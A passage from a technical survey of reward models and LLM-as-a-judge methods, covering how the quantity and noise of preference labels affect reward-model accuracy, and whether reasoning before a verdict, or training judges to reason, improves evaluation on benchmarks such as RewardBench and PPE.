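The table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and labellers. A third dataset, UltraFeedback, supplied about 100,000 pairs labelled by an AI model. Moving from HelpSteer2 to UltraFeedback multiplied the number of labels by 14 and raised the 72B model's MMLU-Pro score by 2.2 points. Moving from UltraFeedback to RLHFlow multiplied the number of labels by only 8 but raised the score by 6.6 points. If the number of labels alone explained the gains, the first move should have produced the larger one.

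One score also fell sharply with RLHFlow, which has a hundred times as many labels as HelpSteer2. On the harmlessness section of RMB, another benchmark for reward models, the 7B model dropped from 72.7 to 62.9 and the 72B model dropped from 69.4 to 60.5.

### When a larger dataset doesn't help

To separate the effect of dataset size from that of content, Shen and colleagues took samples of different sizes from each of four datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels (HH-RLHF), UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. Their base models were a 350-million-parameter model, a 1-billion-parameter model, and the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B.

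On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy generally rose with more labels, and the 7B models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. On MMLU-Pro, the 7B models gained more. The two results are compatible if a large model needs few labels to learn what one group of labellers likes, but can use many more to improve on difficult questions. Gains were highest on SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling, so the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues found does not hold across datasets.

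On RewardBench, more labels from the same dataset usually made no difference to the instruction-tuned Llama's score, and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered much more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every sample size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, apparently on the safety section. They conclude that 10% of a dataset can be enough, and suggest that anyone releasing a new one should report how much better a model does when trained on the full set than on 10 to 25% of it.

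This pattern is close to what fitting would produce, with continued gains on familiar pairs and little or no gain elsewhere. It is also consistent with a version of elicitation in which the model learns which kind of quality to look for from the first few thousand labels and learns little more from the rest.

### Labels that are wrong

Label quality can matter more than quantity, but the harm depends on how the errors arise. Shen and colleagues tested random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of the training pairs. If a labeller prefers an answer with probability η, and the researchers flip a share *p* of the labels, the training data prefers it with probability η′, where:

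$$\eta' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2p)\left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *p* is below one half, the better answer is still preferred, but by a smaller margin. With *p* = 0.3, a 90% preference becomes a 66% one. Shen and colleagues saw much the same in their models. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, but accuracy changed little until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels.

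With 30% of the labels flipped, most of the models kept 90 to 95% of their original accuracy, but Llama 2 7B kept only 79% on HH-RLHF. If its original accuracy was 65%, that would leave it at 51%, about the same as guessing. Random errors also make each label less informative, though more labels can make up for this. At *p* = 0.3 the signal is 40% as strong, so detecting it equally reliably takes roughly six times as many pairs (1/0.4²).

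HH-RLHF may have done badly because many of its labels were doubtful to begin with. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the ten gaps between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. In about 25% of the training pairs, the average favoured the rejected answer, even though all ten models had been trained to prefer the other one. If those labels really are wrong, flipping 30% of all the labels at random would bring the share of wrong labels to 40%.

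In many other pairs, the average gap was close to zero. In one, a person asks for help with an outdoor running routine. A label on that pair carries almost no information, because one reply asks what kind of running they are interested in and the other asks what kind of programme they are looking for.

The researchers sorted the training data by average gap, divided it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two tenths with the most negative gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. Models trained on the next two did about as well as chance, and the rest did much better. Flipping the labels in the worst two tenths made those pairs useful. The tenth with the largest positive gaps was not the best to train on. Its training loss fell quickly to almost zero, which the researchers attribute to models learning surface patterns from pairs that were too easy.

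A worse-than-chance result doesn't prove that the labellers were wrong, however. If every label were a coin flip and a good reward model picked out the half it disagreed with, a new model trained on that half would still learn to prefer the worse answer almost every time. GPT-4's separate labels for held-out pairs are better evidence. They matched the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. But GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences, and the researchers also used it to clean their validation set.

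Wang and colleagues later repeated the exercise on StackExchange votes in their work on WorldPM and drew a different conclusion. A model trained on the pairs that a strong reward model most disagreed with scored 15.8 on RewardBench, so reversing its choices would give 84.2, about as good as a model trained on the pairs the reward model agreed with. They argue that the disputed pairs reflect real differences in preference, and that filtering them out mainly teaches the new model to copy the filter. But the same pairs also taught the model to prefer wrong answers on PPE's checkable questions, where it scored 35.0. Votes that favor wrong answers are hard to defend as a legitimate difference in taste, although selecting pairs by disagreement will have exaggerated the effect.

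How much filtering helps depends on the source of the pairs. Removing pairs whose labels didn't match a reward model's ranking raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for StackExchange. In another test with 2 million StackExchange pairs, filtering with two strong reward models together raised accuracy on PPE's checkable answers from 63.2 to 65.5 but didn't improve RewardBench scores.

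### Getting more from each comparison

Developers can also record how strong a preference is. The Bradley-Terry loss treats a unanimous verdict in the same way as a narrow majority. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used a dataset with four annotations per comparison and treated agreement among annotators as a sign of strength. Their method ranks a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger score gaps. If *s* is the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, the probability that comparison *i* comes first in its group is:

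$$P(i \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last, so the loss also pushes every real gap above zero. When the group has only one comparison, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

Using agreement in this way raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, or matched the standard method's score with about 30% fewer pairs. It may not save labour, because each comparison needs several annotators. Signals that are easier to collect did worse. Annotators' response times did not help, and their own ratings of preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from larger vote margins in forum data. Pairs that differed by one or two votes worked nearly as well for training as pairs that differed by more than ten, except on RewardBench,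 where the smaller margins led to a score about five points lower.

### Twenty-six million curated pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to improve the quantity and quality of preference labels together. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking.

In the first stage, human annotators labelled a small set of pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. The researchers trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it misjudged, and retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each one. A group of strong language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The second stage covered the remaining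 millions without human help. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with an existing label with high confidence, the pair stayed in the dataset unchanged. Language models dealt with the doubtful pairs.

The researchers trained eight reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, starting from small Qwen3 and Llama 3 models that were apparently already instruction-tuned. The table compares four of them with two earlier reward models.

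| Reward model | Human votes (PPE) | Checkable answers (PPE) | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 | 62.5 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2 | 64.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 65.3 | 68.3 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 69.5 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
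| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

INF-ORM had the highest average of the earlier open reward models in the comparison, and a model with about a fortieth of its parameters scored higher. Newer base models explain some of this, but scores also rose between two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The second-generation model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while the earlier one, trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 71.8. That is a gain of 12.3 points from about 325 times as many pairs, or about 1.5 points per doubling. The extra pairs don't account for the whole gain, because the labels had also improved. Liu and colleagues report that their ablations, experiments that leave out one part of the method at a time, showed benefits from both more pairs and better labels.

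Model size still matters with 26 million preference pairs. The largest Qwen3 model agreed with human votes 5.3 points more than the smallest and scored 16.9 points higher on RewardBench 2. The smallest model predicts votes better than INF-ORM does but scores 15 points lower on RewardBench 2, where many items depend on facts or precise instructions. In this comparison, labels compensated for a small base model much more on questions of taste than on questions of knowledge.

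The scores on PPE's checkable answers don't fit this account. A 0.6B model can solve few of these problems, yet it was right more often than INF-ORM. Some of the 40 public sources may overlap with the test questions, which would inflate its score. The labels may also have taught it to recognise signs of a correct answer that it could not have discovered alone. Annotators with search engines and strong language models had already worked out which answers were right, and the small model trained on 26 million of their verdicts. Training on the labels would then pass on the results of evaluations by people and larger models, rather than only eliciting what the base model knows or fitting the labellers' tastes.

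## Do prompted judges do better if they reason before the verdict?

A prompted judge hasn't been trained for judging, so it has to do its own checking. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a judge that gives its verdict first can do little checking beforehand. If it writes a chain of thought first, it can work through a calculation and use the result of each step in the next.

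Reasoning could also make verdicts worse. A judge usually writes only one chain, and its verdict then depends on that chain. Suppose that in half of the chains it might write, a judge notices a flaw in an answer and scores it 4 out of 9, and in the other half it misses the flaw and gives 8. The overall probability of a score *s* for an input *x* is an average over all possible chains *c*:

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, c)$$

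If a judge is equally likely to score an answer 4 or 8, the average score is 6. After the judge writes one chain of reasoning, nearly all the probability is on one of those two scores, and you can't tell from the output that the other was just as likely.

### The most likely score and the average score

How much this matters depends on how developers read the verdict. Before a judge prints a score, it gives a probability to every possible score. Developers usually take the most likely one and discard the rest, but they can also compute an average in which each score counts in proportion to its probability. In this made-up example, a judge scores two answers:

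| | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Answer B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.7 |

The most likely scores are tied, but the averages favour A. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) similarly divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. The judge would print the same "yes" whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99.

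*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readings on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with human judgments. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each answer separately, scored both answers in one prompt, or named the better answer. In each case they gave the verdict either at once or after a brief explanation.

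The average score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, mainly because averaging breaks ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers separately without an explanation, its most likely scores were tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. A tie counts as half correct, and the average score was higher for the better answer in 69% of those pairs. Breaking the ties should therefore add 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.5), or 6.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of the 7.1 points that Llama gained from averaging.

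With averaged scores, judges without a chain of thought beat judges with one in 30 of 40 comparisons. One of the four models, Prometheus-2, is a fine-tuned judge. Without Prometheus-2, the count is 21 of 30, with one tie. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for two of the prompted judges.

| Judge and task | Most likely verdict, with chain of thought | Most likely verdict, without | Average, with chain of thought | Average, without |
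|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scores each answer | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, names the better answer | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores each answer | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names the better answer | 68.9 | 58.9 | 74.2 | 68.6 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to sharpening, in which the model follows one line of reasoning and its probabilities bunch around a single score. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, the standard deviation of its scores was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without a chain of thought and 0.3 with one. The average is then close to the most likely score and loses most of its advantage over it. Small models that had to name the better of two answers were an exception. The researchers suggest that comparing answers is harder for these models, so they gain more from reasoning than they lose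 in information.

The experiment asked for reasoning with only one prompt per task and read the verdict after a single chain. Averaging the verdicts from many chains would estimate the sum in the formula above and might recover much of the lost information, but would take more compute. The harm may therefore come more from relying on one chain than from reasoning itself.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that averaging usually beat taking the most likely score, although the best range of scores varied between judges and datasets. But the probabilities are better for ranking answers than for measuring confidence. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), most of a judge's verdict probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Answers given an average 3% chance of being better were better in 31% of cases. Asking the judge to state a probability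 in words cut the average error from 0.27 to 0.12.

### Thinking on and off

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps judges comes from models that had already learned to reason at length. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models can answer directly or write out long reasoning first, which Alibaba calls thinking mode. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models on RewardBench with the same prompts in both modes. Each judge picked the better of two answers and saw every pair in both orders.

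| Judge | Thinking | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| | On | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| | On | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| | On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised the average score by about 10 points at every model size, but the gains were uneven. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety. With the 4B model, thinking changed 22.5% of the hard chat verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%.

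On safety, a written list of criteria worked better than thinking for the two larger models. It raised the 4B model's accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% with thinking. The criteria defined a good refusal and penalised needless refusals. Jayarao and colleagues point out that safety verdicts depend on a policy, and that a judge can't work out the details of a policy by reasoning about the answers.

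The 4B model used about 1.8 times as much computation when thinking as when answering directly. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt took 8.2 times as much and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. However, these figures include the computation for reading the prompt, which is the same whether or not the model thinks. Thinking probably increases the delay by more than it increases the computation, because a model writes its reasoning one token at a time.

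Thinking also made the 4B model's verdicts more consistent. Jayarao and colleagues changed something irrelevant about a pair of answers and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. Consistency rose from 83% without thinking to 91% with it when they swapped the order of the answers, and from 74% to 83% when another model had padded out the worse answer. It rose from 87% to 92% when they told the judge that 90% of people preferred one answer, and from 89% to 94% when they added a story about one assistant's volunteer work. On hard chat, however, claims about who had written an answer changed the verdict slightly more often with thinking on.

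A judge can be consistently wrong, so the gain in consistency alone would not show better evaluation. In the reasoning section, we can roughly separate errors caused by answer order from stable mistakes. Without thinking, about 23% of the 4B model's verdicts were wrong, and swapping the order changed its choice on about 24% of pairs. Each of those pairs has one right and one wrong verdict, so together they account for about 12 of the 23 points. The remaining 11 points come from pairs the model got wrong in both orders. With thinking, the share of such pairs fell from about 11% to about 2%. Thinking therefore seems to have corrected stable mistakes as well as reducing the effect of order.

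### Why the results point in different directions

The two studies agree more closely where their methods match. Jayarao and colleagues asked small judges to name the better answer and used the verdict they printed. When Wang and colleagues did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, it was also 10 points more accurate with a chain of thought. The evidence against reasoning comes mainly from averaged scores, which Jayarao and colleagues did not test. Without a chain of thought, Llama reached 79.3% on RewardBench when it scored each answer and the scores were averaged, 20 points more than when it named the better answer. A Qwen 3 model with thinking off might gain from the same change, which would narrow the gap between thinking on and off.

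The reasoning also differed. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, which may do little more than justify a first impression. A model trained to reason can write much more and may go back to correct an early mistake. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen 3 judges wrote a short explanation even with thinking off, and turning thinking on still made them much better at judging maths and code. Long reasoning therefore adds something beyond a short explanation. These models learn to reason mostly on problems with checkable answers, so the skill apparently transfers to judging without training for it, which is good evidence for elicitation.

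Task type can't explain the whole disagreement. When Llama scored answers separately and the researchers averaged the scores, dropping the chain of thought helped most in RewardBench's reasoning section (70.2% to 81.9%). Thinking helped the Qwen 3 4B judge most in the same section. Some of those pairs can be judged by how the answers look, and averaging may pick up slight preferences based on appearance, whereas long reasoning is more likely to find the error.

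### Reasoning that comes with the answer

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges a question and another model's answer, with or without that model's reasoning. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own and replied only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The study therefore measures how persuasive the answering model's reasoning is, not whether a judge should reason.

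In one test, Qwen3-8B judged Qwen3-32B's answers to 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Of those answers, 35.6% were right. When the judge was also shown the reasoning behind each answer, the share of answers it passed rose from 63.8% to 93.6%, and the share of its verdicts that were correct fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

| Share of all 500 answers | Without the reasoning | With the reasoning |
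|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 27.0% | 35.2% |
| Wrong answers passed | 36.8% | 58.4% |
| Right answers not passed | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Wrong answers not passed | 27.6% | 6.0% |

The judge passed more right answers, which gained it 8.2 points, and more wrong answers, which lost it 21.6, for a net loss of 13.4. The loss outweighed the gain because most answers were wrong. The reasoning often contained a mistake near the start and then followed coherently from it, so a judge that lacked the relevant fact had little basis for rejecting it.

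The same tendency can look like an improvement when most answers are right. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning behind another set of answers. But 94% of those answers were right, so a judge that passed every answer would have been 94% accurate. On a set of harder maths problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9%, although Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 52.9% to 63.6%.

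Stronger judges sometimes used the reasoning to find mistakes. Seeing the reasoning behind Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions raised agreement from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered Claude's agreement from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning is more convincing even when it is wrong.

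Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With these at the beginning, Qwen3-8B passed 61% of answers instead of 91%, and GPT-4o passed 18% instead of 49%. The effect was smaller when the statements came at the end. The answers had not changed, so both judges were treating coherent reasoning as evidence of a correct answer. Tu and colleagues did not test whether judges respond to their own reasoning in the same way. If they do, a fluent chain could make a wrong verdict more confident, which would fit the sharpening that Wang and colleagues observed.

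### Checkable problems, factual questions and taste

Reasoning is usually worth its cost when judges assess checkable problems. Across JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains in maths and coding, where a judge has to verify intermediate steps. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with reference grades on which proofs should pass rose from 72% with minimal reasoning to 84% with the most. But the benefit eventually levels off. On a different sample, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84% of proofs both at its default setting and when it wrote about four times as much reasoning, at four times the cost.

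More reasoning can lower accuracy on part of a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to judge AI agents that operate a computer. At maximum effort, the largest model identified the agents' subgoals almost as well as people did (97.0% against 98.4%). But with more reasoning, two of the three models generally became worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible. The largest called 9.7% of subgoals infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, which suggests that longer reasoning made it too likely to call a subgoal feasible.

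Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict helped little on factual questions and sometimes hurt. When a judge can recall the fact both with and without reasoning, its two verdicts usually agree, and when it can't recall the fact either way, reasoning can't supply it. Some reasoning may still help a judge use evidence it has been given. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests judges on very long videos, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 51.7% with minimal reasoning, 59.2% with a little and 59.7% with the most. The remaining difficulty was mainly finding the relevant part of the video. A judge of factual answers will often gain more from a search tool or a reliable reference than from a longer chain of thought.

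The evidence that reasoning helps judges is weakest on matters of taste, partly because few studies test it there. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared judges on sets of similar answers written by one model. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, and deeper reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent. A consistent judge can still disagree with people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models in 55.2% of comparisons with stories by other models, while a prompted judge preferred them in 59 of 60 pairs. That study did not compare judges with and without reasoning, but averaging over many chains of thought would not correct a preference that nearly all of them share.

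## Does training a judge to reason make it evaluate better?

A prompted judge reasons the way its general training taught it. Developers can also train a model to reason about which answer is better, using preference labels to decide which reasoning to reinforce. The reasoning then draws on the base model's abilities, while the labels determine which verdicts count as right. To measure what the reasoning adds, researchers need to compare models that differ only in whether they reason, and few studies do this.

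### Writing a verdict and writing reasons

In October 2024, Mahan and colleagues used the same preference pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a scalar reward model, as a generative reward model that outputs only a verdict, and as several generative reward models that reason before giving one. The best reasoning model was trained on both its successful and failed attempts, while one trained only on its successes was hardly better than the untrained model.

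One training set, UltraFeedback, had 61,000 pairs on general requests. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the scalar, verdict-only and best reasoning versions all scored about 73 to 74%. The generative models' scores on RewardBench, which was outside their training data, show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

| RewardBench accuracy | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6 | 77.8 |
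| After training on UltraFeedback | 78.9 | 81.9 |

Reasoning raised the score by about 17 points before training and 3 points after it. The paper also gives a score of 75.2 for the untrained model with reasoning, which would make the first gain about 15 points. Training on the labels therefore gave the verdict-only model most of the improvement that reasoning had given the untrained model. The remaining advantage of reasoning was mainly in the safety section.

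Even those 3 points depend on extra computation. The reasoning model scored 81.9% by majority vote over 32 chains of thought. With a single chain it scored 78.5%, slightly less than the verdict-only model. Voting should help a verdict-only model much less, because the majority verdict will nearly always be the one to which the model already assigned the highest probability.

Training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, coding and logic problems, gave a very different result.

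| Model | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench reasoning section |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Scalar | about 94 | below 50 |
| Verdict only | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Trained to reason | 90.2 | 87.2 |

The two models that didn't reason did best on familiar pairs but worse than the untrained model on unfamiliar ones, which looks like fitting the preference labels. On the unfamiliar pairs, writing a verdict instead of producing a score added at least 20 points, and reasoning added another 16. The verdict-only model keeps the base model's original output layer and reads both answers together, and either difference could explain the first gain.

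The reasoning model did better only on the kind of problem it had trained on. In RewardBench's other sections, it scored 75.0%, while the untrained model scored 78.0%.

### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Most newer reasoning judges learn by reinforcement learning. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two of Meta's Llama models with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each preference pair, it works as follows:

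1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and writes several chains of thought, each ending in a verdict. J1 writes five.
2. A program gives each chain a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. Training raises the probability of the chains that did better than average and lowers the probability of the rest.

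The third step computes what researchers call the advantage of chain *i*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

If four of five verdicts match the label, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each matching chain gets an advantage of +0.5 and the other gets −2. If all five match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where only some of the judge's verdicts match the label.

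This procedure doesn't check the reasoning. Suppose the label is wrong, and four chains identify a real error in the chosen answer while the fifth misses it. The first four each get −0.5 and the fifth gets +2. Similarly, if labellers tend to choose longer answers, training will reinforce chains that praise an answer for being "comprehensive". The judge can then give a plausible argument for a preference it learned from the labels.

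An experiment by Mahan and colleagues shows that training a judge to reason can work badly when the judge learns from explanations written to justify a known answer. They told a model which answer the label favoured, asked it to explain why that answer was better, and trained a judge on the explanations. They compared this judge with the one that had learned from its own reasoning, written without seeing the label. They trained both judges on UltraInteract for three rounds.

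| Round | Explanations of a known label: UltraInteract | RewardBench | Judge's own reasoning: UltraInteract | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1 | 68.6 | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 88.4 | 79.9 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 58.2 | 90.2 | 79.2 |

By the third round, the two judges were equally good on familiar pairs but 21 points apart on RewardBench. One possible reason is that an explanation written to justify a verdict already chosen involves no real checking, so the judge learns to argue for verdicts without learning how to reach them.

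Mahan and colleagues suggest a different cause: the explanations were unlike anything the judge would have written itself, so its reasoning on new tasks drifted from the reasoning it was trained on. They have some evidence for this. A judge first trained on GPT-4's reasoning, filtered for correct verdicts, scored 69.6% on RewardBench, compared with 77.3% for one first trained on its own. After two more rounds of training on its own reasoning, the GPT-4-trained judge reached 78.3%. Training a judge to imitate another model's reasoning can therefore make it worse even when that model wasn't shown the label in advance.

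Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because the judge writes its own reasoning without seeing the label. It still has to predict the label, which it can do by evaluating the answers or by guessing what the labellers liked.

### Correct answers and human votes

J1's training data contain no human preference labels, so labellers' tastes can have little influence on them. Of its 22,000 pairs, 5,000 come from maths problems, with a wrong solution as the rejected answer. The other 17,000 start from real users' requests. For each of these, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that version. The result, which doesn't quite fit the original request, is the rejected answer.

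Whitehouse and colleagues compare the larger J1 model, which started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with two other judges built on that same Llama model. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 chains of thought from R1 to improve its general reasoning. The other, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs as J1 but with DPO.

| Judge | Human votes (PPE) | Checkable answers (PPE) | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
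|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.9 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 85.4 |
| With DeepSeek's general reasoning training | 66.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 86.9 |
| EvalPlanner | 65.6 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 93.8 |
| J1 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 93.3 |

All three kinds of training made the model better at recognising correct answers, but none clearly changed how often it agreed with human votes. J1 gained 7.2 points on checkable answers and 0.4 points on agreement with votes. With about 10,000 votes in the test, the 0.4-point gain could easily be chance.

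General reasoning training accounts for 5.4 of the 7.2 points gained on checkable answers and most of the gain on RM-Bench, although it was not meant to train a judge. This favours elicitation, since the judge seems to have applied a general skill. On JudgeBench, however, general reasoning training lowered the score from 48.6 to 46.0, while J1 reached 60.0.

The gains on RewardBench have a different source. Both models that trained on the 22,000 pairs scored above 93, while the general reasoning model scored 86.9. J1 improved most in the safety and hard chat sections. Most of J1's rejected training answers closely resemble the off-topic answers in hard chat, so part of its RewardBench score may come from familiarity with that kind of answer.

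The smaller J1, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, improved on both halves of PPE, from 56.4 to 60.3 on votes and from 54.7 to 59.2 on checkable answers. The untrained model often changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, so some of this improvement could come from better consistency. For checkable answers, the published accuracies are enough to calculate how often each judge was right in both orders, only one, or neither.

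| 8B judge | Right in both orders (%) | Right in one order (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.2 | 48.4 | 21.4 |
| J1 | 39.1 | 39.4 | 21.5 |
| J1, rewarded for consistent verdicts | 43.9 | 28.8 | 27.3 |

Training turned many inconsistent verdicts into correct ones, but the share of stable mistakes didn't fall. Rewarding the third judge only when it was right in both orders made it more consistent than the ordinary J1, but not more accurate. It gave consistent verdicts on 10.6% more of the pairs, and a little over half of those extra verdicts were wrong.

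Whitehouse and colleagues also trained versions of J1 that score each answer separately. The 70B version did poorly with a single chain of thought, apparently because it often gave both answers the same score. Averaging its scores over 32 chains raised its accuracy on checkable answers from 64.9% to 74.8%, above the 73.7% that the ordinary J1 reached by voting over 32 chains. Its agreement with human votes rose from 50.8% to 65.1%, still no higher than the untrained model's.

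Most of the paper's other experiments vary the reward, the prompt or the form of the verdict, usually with small effects. None of them trains a model on the same 22,000 pairs to give a verdict without reasoning, so the results show that the whole method works but can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the pairs.

### Scalar models do better on human votes

Some scalar reward models agree with the votes more often than J1, which stopped near 66%, so noise in the votes doesn't explain J1's result. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B beat J1 on both votes (70.6%) and checkable answers (75.1%) with about a ninth of the parameters. J1 was trained on a tiny fraction of the data that the Skywork model used, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, but it shows that a judge can reach this level without generating any text.

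DeepSeek built a scalar and a generative reward model of the same size, which allows a closer comparison. The generative one, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, writes criteria for each question and a critique before it gives a score. Whitehouse and colleagues list 237,000 preference pairs for both models and reprint the models' PPE results.

| DeepSeek reward model | Human votes | Checkable answers | Maths | Coding |
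|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.2 | 68.8 |
| Generative | 64.7 | 59.8 | 68.8 | 50.1 |
| Generative, 32 attempts combined by another reward model | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 50.8 |

The scalar model did better on votes and on checkable answers, and its largest lead was in coding, where reasoning should help. Combining 32 attempts by the generative model did not close the gap. The two models may differ in other ways, since the generative one was first trained on more than a million examples of judging. This is still a clear case of a judge that learned to write out its reasoning and evaluated worse than a scalar model trained on similar data.

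Reasoning should help little with subjective preferences, because a chain of thought can reveal a wrong calculation but not whether visitors to Chatbot Arena like bullet points. The judge has to learn that from labels, and a scalar model can learn it just as well. J1's training pairs contained almost no information about such preferences. DeepSeek-GRM's training set probably contained more, but the model still agreed with fewer votes than its scalar counterpart.

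### The same labels, with and without reasoning

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the experiment missing from the work on J1. Its judge first classifies a question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and compares the two answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. The reward depends only on the final verdict, whereas *S2J* also rewarded the judge's own solution.

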